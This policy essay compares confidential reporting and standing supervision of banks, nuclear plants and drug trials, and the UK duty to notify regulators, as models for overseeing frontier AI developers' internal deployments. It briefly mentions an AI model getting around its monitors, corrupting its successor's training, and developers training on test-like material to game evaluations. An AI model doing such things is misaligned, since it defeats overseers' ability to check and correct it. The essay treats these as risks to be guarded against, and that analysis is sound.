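# Confidential reporting to bank, nuclear and drug regulators as a model for AI

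## What confidential reporting to a regulator is, and why it is proposed for AI

Confidential reporting to a regulator means that a company must give a public authority information that the public does not see, or sees only later. Banks, nuclear plant operators and drug developers in the United States all have such duties. A bank shows examiners its internal risk assessments, a plant operator notifies the nuclear regulator within hours when a safety system trips, and a drug developer submits its trial plans before anyone takes the first dose. AI governance researchers have proposed similar duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, especially for what they do with a model before releasing it. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require some reports of this kind.

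Governments impose such duties because a company usually knows far more about its own risks than any official does, and has reasons to keep quiet. Rivals could use the information, a regulator could fine the company, and injured customers could sue. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power and pharmaceuticals but not banking. It lists legal uncertainty and fear of liability among the top reasons that people and companies give for not reporting.

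Voluntary reporting sometimes works. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator and removes the reporters' identities, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. But when the railroad regulator copied the design, again with NASA as host, only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim think AI developers might be as hard to recruit as the railroads, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models.

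A legal duty to report works only if it has no loopholes. Wei and Heim cite work by Kesari on state laws that required companies to disclose data breaches but exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### The five parts of a reporting system

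Any reporting system has to specify who must report, what triggers a report, how soon the report is due, who may see it, and how it is checked.

Most of the difficulty in designing a reporting rule is deciding what should trigger a report. A rule can list specific events, set a threshold of harm, or make the company report on a schedule whether or not anything has happened. It can also cover events that hurt nobody. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of the nuclear rules, which cover many precursors to a large accident, including events that never came close to causing one. One reason to cover harmless events is that they can far outnumber harmful ones. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a system that waited for major harm would have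 missed nearly all of them.

A shorter deadline gets a report to the regulator sooner but can make it less accurate. One solution is to require a quick first notice and a fuller account later, which Wei and Heim suggest may suit severe AI incidents. Deciding who must report is also difficult, because a supplier or an employee may know of a fault before the company's management does. How candid a report is depends partly on who may see it. The regulator also needs some way to check reports, or it has to take the company's word for what happened.

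One of the seven dimensions in Wei and Heim's framework is the system's goal, which can be to learn from incidents or to hold somebody responsible for them. They found that few systems pursue both, since a company that expects a fine has a reason to report less. The framework has no separate entry for deadlines, and it treats audits as one of several things the recipient may do after receiving a report. Deadlines and audits should have separate entries where the regulator has almost no other source of knowledge, as is roughly the case with AI work inside a company.

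### The three US systems

A US bank needs a charter to operate and, in practice, federal insurance to take deposits from the public. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charters national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures deposits, and the Federal Reserve oversees the companies that own banks. They divide the supervision of banks among themselves and the states. They can refuse a merger, order a bank to stop a practice, or remove its managers. Supervision is oversight in which officials may demand non-public information from a firm and use judgment about how to act on it. According to Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, bank supervisors may read internal documents, interview employees at every level, evaluate new products before they go to market, and require changes when they see a worrying pattern, all without first opening an investigation.

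The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian power reactors. A company obtains a construction permit and then an operating license, or a single combined license, and the commission can stop the plant from running by suspending or revoking the license. The company, called the licensee, must report events to the commission within a fixed time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, it has one, four or eight hours to notify the commission, depending on the event. According to NRC training material, these event reports are meant to help emergency response and to feed operating experience back into the running of plants. On July 1, 2026, the commission proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules, which its chairman hopes to have ready for a final review around the end of the year, according to Power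 Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

A drug developer (the "sponsor") must file an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing an unapproved drug in people, and the agency can delay or suspend the trial with an order called a clinical hold. The sponsor also needs the FDA's approval before selling the drug, and the agency can later withdraw that approval. The FDA therefore learns about a drug long before any patient can buy it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this with AI regulation, where most obligations begin when a company releases a system to outside users.

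In all three industries, the duty to report is tied to a permission that companies need, so the regulator can withhold that permission from a company that reports badly. US developers need no comparable permission to train an AI model. Wills proposes creating one through a statute that would ban developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision.

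Set against the five parts, the three systems look like this:

| | Banks | Nuclear power | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Banks and the companies that own them | Licensees | Sponsors of trials; companies with approved drugs |
| What triggers a report | A regular schedule, or a supervisor's request | Listed events and conditions, including some that harmed nobody | A plan to test or sell a drug; serious harms in trials or after sale |
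| Deadline | Set by the schedule or the request | One, four or eight hours for the first notice | Before human trials and before sale; a fixed number of days for serious harms |
| Who may see it | For examination findings, the agencies and the bank; for basic financial returns, everyone | For most event reports, everyone, soon after filing | During trials, mainly the FDA; after approval, the public sees part of the file |
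| How officials check it | Examiners read documents and question staff | Inspectors work at the plant | Reviewers study the trial data; inspectors visit trial sites |

### How secret the reports are

The nuclear reporting system is mostly public. The NRC's *Reports Associated with Events* page gives access to event notifications, more detailed licensee event reports, inspection reports, and reports of defects in components. The archive of event notifications goes back to 1999, and *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2* (Lochbaum, 2013) described how the commission posted new ones every working morning. Details of plant security stay closed, but anyone can generally find out which reactors had trouble last week. This openness is probably easier to maintain because, according to the NRC, the vast majority of event reports are routine.

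Bank examination is the most confidential of the three. Bank regulators treat what they produce or collect while supervising a bank as confidential supervisory information, which even the bank may not disclose without the regulator's permission. Drug regulation falls between banking and nuclear regulation, because much of what the FDA knows during a trial becomes public only if it approves the drug.

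"Confidential reporting" covers arrangements that differ a lot in practice. In the strict sense, a confidential report stays with the regulator unless the agency releases it or another law requires its release. With delayed disclosure, the regulator sees the information before the public does, perhaps by a day for a reactor and by years for a drug. With public disclosure, everyone gets the information at the same time, as when an AI developer publishes a system card, which describes a new model's abilities and the tests it went through.

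Whether a company shares information voluntarily is a separate question from who sees it. Voluntary sharing can give outsiders closer access than many legal duties do. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, mention an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. But a company that shares by choice can decline the next request, and the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to decline.

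Charnock and colleagues give several reasons for AI developers not to publish everything. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up their own research. A description of the systems that monitor a model could help a person, or the model itself, get around them. Pressure to publish may also discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, because it would have to disclose what it found. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the report by subject. Details of safeguards against malicious employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because they could help such an employee, while most of the material on misbehavior by the AI itself could appear in a public summary.

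These are decent arguments for keeping some details from the public, but confidentiality solves only part of the original problem. A confidential report still goes to the body that can impose penalties, and Charnock and colleagues accept that regulators may dislike what they read. Another worry is that the other side in a lawsuit could obtain the reports through discovery, the process by which parties get each other's documents. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery.

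### Why the proposals concern work inside AI companies

The proposals center on internal deployment, a developer's use of an AI model inside the company, often before any public release. Definitions vary, which affects when a report is due. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count only systems that a developer makes available exclusively to itself, and Kwon and Casper do much the same. Charnock and colleagues object that this excludes publicly available models that also do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining the infrastructure the next model depends on. The objection seems right for reporting purposes, because under the narrow definition a developer could end its duty to report on a model by releasing it, then keep using it internally with fewer safeguards and wider access.

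Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before launching it. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, from February 24, 2026. It announced the model on April 7 and gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Delaney and colleagues believe that the internal period has generally shortened since GPT-4, but the evidence is thin. For GPT-5 they can point only to three weeks of testing by outsiders, and OpenAI may have used the model for longer. They also think the trend might reverse, because a company whose model speeds up its own research may not want to sell that model to competitors.

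Outsiders learn very little during this period. Once a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers test it, and journalists and rivals look for its weaknesses. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals. Regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which systems a company has internally, what those systems can do, or how the company uses them. Officials need this information to direct their oversight, but they could compel companies to provide it only through that oversight.

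Among internal uses of AI, these researchers worry most about AI research automation, in which AI systems build and study AI systems. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons to report on it. A model that does research needs access to the company's code, training infrastructure and computing power, so it can do more damage if it misbehaves, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. The work may also move faster than people can oversee it. And the extent of automation is an early sign of progress, since a company whose models do much of its research may soon have considerably better models.

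Almost everything the public knows about that extent comes from the companies. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generates approximately 90% of the company's code. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a figure of over 80% of merged code for May 2026. The later figure is lower, presumably because the two count different things, but an outsider cannot tell. Kwon and Casper also cite OpenAI's targets of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the first target by its own measurements.

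Researchers who look to nuclear power, drugs and finance for ways to regulate AI tend to be hopeful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how the field uses nuclear comparisons, calls the work on domestic safety rules "quite optimistic." This optimism depends heavily on the last of the five parts. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check. They add that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the safety frameworks they must publish leave a written record that regulators can hold against them later. However, a written record exposes a false report only after somebody has learned the truth another way, and banks and nuclear plants have examiners and on-site inspectors for that.

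## How bank supervisors collect, check and protect confidential information

Banks send US supervisors standard forms on a schedule, and examiners ask for whatever the forms leave out. This section follows one item through that system, a bank's estimate of how much cash it could raise if many depositors wanted their money back at once.

### From a form to a finding

Every quarter each insured bank files a public call report, a standard set of accounts covering its deposits, loans and securities. A quarterly report is too slow to show a bank run, so large banks also file a confidential liquidity report, form FR 2052a, which lists the cash they expect to receive and pay out, broken down by type and date. The largest banks file it every business day and the others monthly. For the annual stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession, banks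 also submit confidential data on individual loans. The Fed publishes each bank's results but not the loan data.

None of these forms shows whether the bank's own estimate is sound. To check this, examiners send the bank a list of documents to provide, such as the model behind the estimate, the minutes of the committee that approved it, and any criticism from the bank's internal auditors. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, but they usually just ask. They also meet regularly with managers and directors, which lets them ask questions whose answers are hard to record on a form. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout, Hirtle and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of asking a manager how he or she got comfortable with a decision.

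If the examiners think the estimate is too optimistic, they send the bank a written finding. The Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) call this a "matter requiring attention", and the Fed calls more urgent findings "matters requiring immediate attention". The bank has to reply with a plan and dates for fixing the problem, and the finding stays open until supervisors accept the fix. If the bank is too slow, the agency can negotiate an informal agreement, which stays confidential, or issue a formal order, which it generally has to publish.

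The finding also affects the bank's rating. Supervisors score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS), then give it an overall score. The bank's directors and managers learn the scores, but its depositors and shareholders don't. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium and block it from buying other companies, so examiners have considerable leverage long before they issue an order.

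### Who owns the information and whom a bank may tell

The finding and the rating are confidential supervisory information. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, last overhauled in 2020, this information belongs to the Fed's Board even when the only copy in use is on the bank's computers. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also claim ownership of their examination reports. The Fed's rule exempts documents that a bank prepared for its own business and still holds. The bank therefore owns its liquidity model, while the Board owns the examiners' letter criticizing the model.

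A bank may share supervisory information with its parent company, and with its own directors, officers and employees when they need it for their work. The bank may also share it with outside lawyers and auditors, and with consultants who have agreed in writing to keep it confidential, though the conditions differ somewhat between agencies. The bank needs permission to tell almost anyone else, including investors and a possible merger partner. The public can't get the material by asking the agency either, because the Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for bank examination records.

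The agencies enforce these rules. In 2016 the Federal Reserve fined Goldman Sachs $36.3 million for unauthorized use and disclosure of confidential supervisory information. A Goldman employee who had worked at the New York Fed had obtained documents from a former colleague there, and Goldman staff used such information in pitches to clients. The employee pleaded guilty to theft of government property, a charge that was possible only because the government owns the information.

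Confidential supervisory information is harder to protect in lawsuits. Courts recognize a bank examination privilege, which lets an agency resist handing over its examiners' opinions and recommendations. In *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), a federal appeals court reasoned that supervision depends on a continuing exchange of comments and responses, and that both sides would be more guarded if they expected outsiders to read it. The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank can't waive it. It doesn't cover purely factual material, and a judge can override it after weighing factors such as the documents' relevance, whether the evidence is available elsewhere, and the seriousness of the case. In 1995 another appeals court held, in *In re Bankers Trust*, that the Fed's secrecy rule could not by itself excuse a bank from producing documents in a lawsuit.

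Suppose a bank's lawyers have written a memo about whether its liquidity disclosures are accurate. A company that shows such a memo to an outsider ordinarily loses the right to withhold it from everyone else, and most federal appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency. That would give banks a strong reason to keep their most candid documents from examiners. Congress addressed this in 2006 with section 1828(x) of Title 12 of the US Code, which lets a bank give a privileged document to a banking supervisor and keep its privilege against everyone else. This is probably one of the easier parts of the system to copy, because it makes companies more willing to share without giving officials any new power.

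### Reports that a bank must send without being asked

Banks, like nuclear plant operators, must report certain events, most commonly in a suspicious activity report. When a bank suspects that a transaction involves money laundering or another crime, it generally has 30 days from detecting the facts to report it to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, since the customer could then move the money or destroy evidence.

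The law also gives the bank a safe harbor, which protects it from liability to the customer for making the report. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the bank must suspect a crime in good faith to qualify. The Eleventh Circuit required this, while the First and Second Circuits read no such condition into the statute. Protection without that condition gives banks more certainty, but it also removes a reason not to file weak reports. A bank faces penalties for missing a crime and almost none for reporting an innocent customer. Financial institutions of all kinds filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) used an economic model to show how high fines for failing to report can make reports less useful, because investigators can no longer tell which ones the bank takes seriously. An AI reporting rule with heavy penalties and vague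 criteria for when to report could have the same problem.

Since 2022, a bank has had to notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has materially disrupted its operations, or is reasonably likely to. The disruption has to affect services to a material portion of its customers, a major business line, or operations whose failure could threaten US financial stability. The bank can phone or email, with no set form, because the agencies wanted an early warning more than an analysis. The 36 hours start when the bank makes its determination rather than when the incident begins. This spares the bank from reporting every glitch, but it also gives a bank that investigates slowly more time. Companies that provide computing services to banks must separately alert the affected banks as soon as possible if a disruption has lasted, or is likely to last, four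 hours or more.

### Teams that stay with one company

Supervisors examine most banks every 12 to 18 months, but they monitor the largest continuously. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, in 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of about 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest and most complex US bank holding companies. The OCC has its own teams for the national banks that these companies own. A permanent team learns which managers matter and what is normal at that bank, and can follow up on anything unusual without waiting for the next examination.

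The OCC has tended to station examiners at large banks, while UK supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Where supervisors work matters much less than what they can ask for, because most of what they need is in documents and conversations.

Being on site matters more at a nuclear plant than at a bank, because an inspector can hear a pump running badly or see a valve in the wrong position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating site. Its rules require the plant's operator to give them office space and the same immediate access to the plant as a regular employee. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived. Resident inspectors normally have to leave a site after seven years. They mostly check equipment and work directly, whereas bank examiners spend much of their time judging whether a bank's process for managing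 its own risks is sound. An AI supervisor would probably have to do both, since a developer's safety process can look fine on paper while the resulting model does not behave as intended.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. That April, the Federal Reserve published its own inquiry, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, as *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*. The review is unusually informative because the Fed published confidential letters and ratings with it.

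The supervisors had plenty of information. In late 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank managed its liquidity, including its internal stress tests and its plans for raising cash in an emergency, but they kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory. In the summer of 2022 they downgraded the holding company for weak governance and controls, and started work on an informal agreement to make it fix the problems. They also planned to lower the rating for market risk. The bank failed before they finished either the agreement or the market risk downgrade. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for its peers.

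The bank responded to bad results partly by changing its models. When its measurements showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers adopted assumptions that made the exposure look smaller. They did something similar after the bank failed its internal liquidity tests. Examiners with access to the models could see such changes, which is a strong argument for access, but supervisors did not act in time.

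Confidential access helped supervisors learn more about why the bank was badly run, but the main danger was public. The bank's published accounts for 2022 showed roughly $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its entire equity.

Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors did not appreciate how serious the bank's weaknesses were as it tripled in size, and did not force it to fix the ones they had identified. The review said that looser rules for mid-sized banks after 2018 and a change in supervisory culture had encouraged staff to gather more evidence before acting. Michelle Bowman, who took over the Fed's supervision in June 2025, has drawn nearly the opposite lesson, that examiners put too much effort into processes and paperwork and too little into basic financial risk. Both views have some support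 in the record. Supervisors were slow, and the downgrade they completed was about governance, while the bank failed because of interest rates and unstable deposits.

### Capture and secrecy

A supervisor who works with the same company for years may start to see things its way, or may hope to work there later. This is called regulatory capture. Discretion makes supervision flexible, but it also makes capture hard to detect, because an examiner who lets a problem go may have been captured or may have correctly judged that the problem was minor.

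Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't compare the findings with what the supervisor did about them, and often learn of a dispute only after a bank has failed or somebody has leaked information. In 2014 ProPublica and *This American Life* published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made of conversations with colleagues about how to handle Goldman Sachs. Without those recordings, the public could not have judged her complaint that her superiors were too deferential. Secrecy also prevents a bank that thinks its examiners are unreasonable from publishing their letter to prove it.

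The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Large Bank Supervision: OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture* (2019) that the OCC had policies to reduce the risk of capture, but that these had weaknesses, including in how staff documented supervisory decisions. When outsiders can't see a decision as the examiner makes it, an auditor can check it later only if there is a record of who decided what, and why.

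Other remedies try to keep examiners from getting too close to the banks. Agencies rotate staff between banks, typically every five years, and federal law bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the agency, from taking a paid job with a bank they recently supervised. Agencies also examine one subject at many banks at once, which makes lenient treatment of one bank easier to spot. Some reformers would add a designated devil's advocate or have another agency review the supervisors' work. Most of these measures have drawbacks. Rotation, for instance, loses some of the knowledge of one company that a dedicated team is meant to build. None of these measures would have been enough for Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors recorded the problems fairly candidly but took too long to act.

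### Changes since 2025

US bank supervision has since become narrower. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit formal findings mostly to practices that break the law or could materially harm a bank's financial condition. In a statement of operating principles the next month, the Fed likewise told examiners to focus on material financial risks, and to rely more on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem. That saves work, but it leaves more of the checking to the bank. Bowman planned to cut the staff of the Fed Board's supervision division by about 30% by the end of 2026.

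The Fed also changed its ratings for large holding companies in November 2025, so that a company no longer loses its status as well managed because of a single "deficient" score. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had only one such score in 2022, for governance and controls, and would have kept the status under the new rule.

The Fed has moved toward telling banks more about its methods. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models behind its stress test and to invite comments every year on them and on the test scenarios. Banks had long complained that they could neither predict nor challenge their capital requirements. But a bank that knows the model could arrange its portfolio to do well on the test without becoming safer. AI evaluations carry the same risk, perhaps more acutely, since a developer can train an AI model on material resembling a known test.

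### Proposals to supervise AI developers this way

The case for standing supervision of AI developers rests on features they share with big banks. They are complicated, their risks change quickly between product launches, and they have the money and the motive to satisfy the letter of a fixed rule while ignoring its purpose. Only a few developers are at the frontier, so a dedicated team for each would also be affordable. AI supervisors would lack the agreed measures of safety that bank examiners have, such as capital ratios. This probably strengthens the case for judgment over fixed rules, but it also makes a supervisor's judgment harder for others to check.

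Several proposals build on the comparison, and they differ most in who would employ the examiners. Wills would use public servants, as would Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ARI's blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, includes an oversight team modeled on the Fed's standing teams at the largest banks. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants the government to send in independent evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic.

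| Proposal | Who employs the examiners | What they could demand | What they could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | The government | Regular reports, further information on request, a seat at internal meetings | Delays to a release, changes to a system, loss of a license |
| ARI | The government, perhaps later joined by accredited private firms | Model tests and examinations of safety practices | Nothing themselves; the government could impose penalties and emergency halts |
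| Leicht | Independent organizations, at the government's request | Only what the government gets the company to provide | Nothing; the government would have to act |
| Amodei | Independent organizations that the company picks | Only what the company has agreed to | Nothing, but they could publish |

Wills expects supervisors to begin by passing good safety practices between developers, and to use their stronger powers only if they find serious risks. Developers that share information readily could earn lighter oversight. Supervisors would not depend on a product launch to learn about a model, so they could find out about abilities known only inside the company and watch how it uses its own AI tools. The difficulties he lists include the far higher salaries that AI companies can offer compared with a government agency, and the risk that hackers would target the supervisors to steal the companies'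 secrets.

The more detailed ARI blueprint would cover developers that have used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations) to train a single model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would separately assess whether a developer follows its own published safety framework and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. Private firms might eventually help with the first assessment, but the government would always decide the second. Officials would both test models and examine the company, because each method can reveal problems the other misses. A test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the company responding, and an examination can show that the company never ran the test.

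An incident report or a whistleblower could trigger an extra examination, as could the confidential quarterly filings on research automation that the blueprint would also require. If examiners saw an imminent risk of severe harm that no standard covered, they would have to report it at once. Senior officials could then halt development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This temporary power would address part of the Silicon Valley Bank problem by letting officials act before they had built a complete case, provided someone was willing to sign the order.

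ARI also borrows bank regulators' defenses against capture, with mandatory rotation of examination teams and restrictions on moving between jobs as an examiner and jobs at a developer. Private firms would receive their fees through a regulator-run fund and could earn only a limited share of their revenue from any one developer.

Leicht doubts that a law of this kind will pass soon, or that the government has the people to carry it out. He thinks independent evaluators already have the expertise and the trust of the companies' safety staff, and that embedding them would be less intrusive than embedding officials. They would investigate incidents and permanently monitor safety practices. For now the government could use only informal pressure, which he describes as government by phone call and dislikes. He concedes that evaluators could be captured too, and that the government would need some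 expertise to oversee them. His proposal is quicker to set up than the statutory ones, but its force depends on who holds office and what they want at the time.

### What Anthropic's evaluators can and cannot do

So far, only a voluntary version of this supervision exists for AI. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) summarized Amodei's terms: evaluators would get a desk, a badge, company computers and direct access to employees. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive information but not a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Amodei compared this to bank supervisors working alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators' job would include checking the training process as well as the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

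A week later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, was the first to get the full arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on October 15, 2026 that METR's team had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly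 object to these without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms are a real improvement on earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of the company's August report, relied on that report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. The company made no redactions, but readers had to trust that the possibility of a veto or redactions hadn't influenced the review.

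Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic calls its own comparison with bank examiners imperfect. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their power. Bank examiners can demand nearly everything but publish very little of it, while METR's team can publish its conclusions but can't insist on seeing anything that Anthropic has not agreed to show. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models are off limits. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The exclusion of privileged documents is understandable, since section 1828(x) protects banks that share them with a government supervisor but not AI companies that share them with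 a non-profit. A statute could extend that protection to AI companies, at least when they share with a government supervisor.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that a team of six can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. Six is about a third the size of a Fed team at a giant bank in 2014, and Anthropic has far fewer employees than such a bank, so six doesn't seem absurdly few. But the Fed's teams worked alongside other agencies and could draw on a long history of examinations.

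Independence is a more serious concern. CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. But according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it also relies on for its own research. An evaluator that annoyed a company could lose both, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

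The same article describes a METR project, separate from the embedded team, that shows what a review with good access can produce. METR analyzed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August through late October 2026, and interviewed Anthropic's staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI itself, though METR's researchers disagreed on some points. Outsiders could not have worked this out from public information. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from communicating its more detailed estimates, and no government agency had a right to the unredacted version. Under bank supervision, the supervisor would have received those figures in full, but the public would probably not have seen even the summary.

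## The duty to tell a financial regulator whatever it would expect to know

US bank examiners can demand almost any document, but they have to think to ask for it. Financial firms in the United Kingdom must also volunteer whatever their regulator would reasonably expect to know, even if no rule lists it and no official has asked. This duty is interesting for AI because nobody can yet list everything that could go wrong inside a frontier developer.

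### The rule and its guidance

Two UK regulators enforce the duty. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and major investment firms. In April 2013 they replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had the same rule.

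The FCA's version is Principle 11, one of a dozen short, broad rules that apply to nearly every firm. The FCA's *PRIN 2.1 The Principles* requires a firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators and to disclose appropriately "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". The PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 has almost the same wording. The FCA's *PRIN Schedule 2 Notification requirements* (2024), a table of what firms must report and how soon, lists the time allowed under Principle 11 only as "Appropriate".

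SUP 15, a chapter of the FCA's Handbook that mixes binding rules with guidance, gives the practical detail. Under *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements*, a firm deciding whether to report something first has to ask whether it relates to the firm. It nearly always does, because Principle 11 covers unregulated business and takes account of other companies in the same group.

The firm then has to ask whether the regulator would reasonably expect to hear about the matter. The test is objective, so a firm still has to report something the regulator would reasonably expect to know, even if the firm sincerely thinks it unimportant. The guidance gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, including a major reorganization, a new type of product, a significant failure of internal controls, and a large outsourcing contract. The PRA has made a similar list a binding rule.

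A firm must immediately report the most serious matters, such as a threat to its permission to operate or to the UK financial system, once it has information reasonably suggesting that they may have occurred or may occur in the foreseeable future. For possible future events, it should consider both likelihood and severity. It may therefore have to report a remote risk of disaster even though it wouldn't have to report a minor problem that is more likely.

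The duty covers plans because the FCA expects firms to discuss relevant matters before they make "any internal or external commitments". It also covers suspicions. If a firm suspects an employee of serious dishonesty connected with its regulated business, and the matter is significant, it must tell the FCA immediately, without waiting for an investigation to confirm the suspicion. A report under Principle 11 can be a phone call, though the firm should write if the matter is complex or may require the FCA to act.

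### Two investigations in New York

In September 2009 staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sent a Goldman Sachs banker, Fabrice Tourre, a Wells notice, which warned that they intended to recommend legal action against him for allegedly helping to mislead investors about a mortgage investment called Abacus. He denied the allegation. Tourre had worked on Abacus in New York but had since moved to Goldman Sachs International in London, where his role required the FSA's approval. The firm told the FSA nothing about the matter until April 16, 2010, more than six months after the notice, when the SEC publicly sued Tourre and Goldman's US company.

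The FSA accepted in its *Final Notice* (2010) that Goldman had not deliberately withheld the news. Several senior managers in London knew about the Wells notice but assumed that the firm's lawyers would tell whoever needed to know. The people handling the case in New York were thinking about their own regulator, and nobody told the compliance department in London. The FSA thought the managers' assumption was not unreasonable, but it still fined the firm £17.5 million, reduced from £25 million because Goldman settled early. The fine also covered the poor internal controls that led to the failure to report.

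The same lapse broke a much more specific American rule, which requires brokerage firms to report a Wells notice on a standard form within 30 days of learning of it. According to *Goldman Sachs to Pay $650,000 for Failing to Disclose Wells Notices*, an announcement by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, Goldman took more than seven months to update Tourre's form. The team that filed these forms had not heard about the notice either, so a precise trigger and a fixed deadline worked no better than the vague duty.

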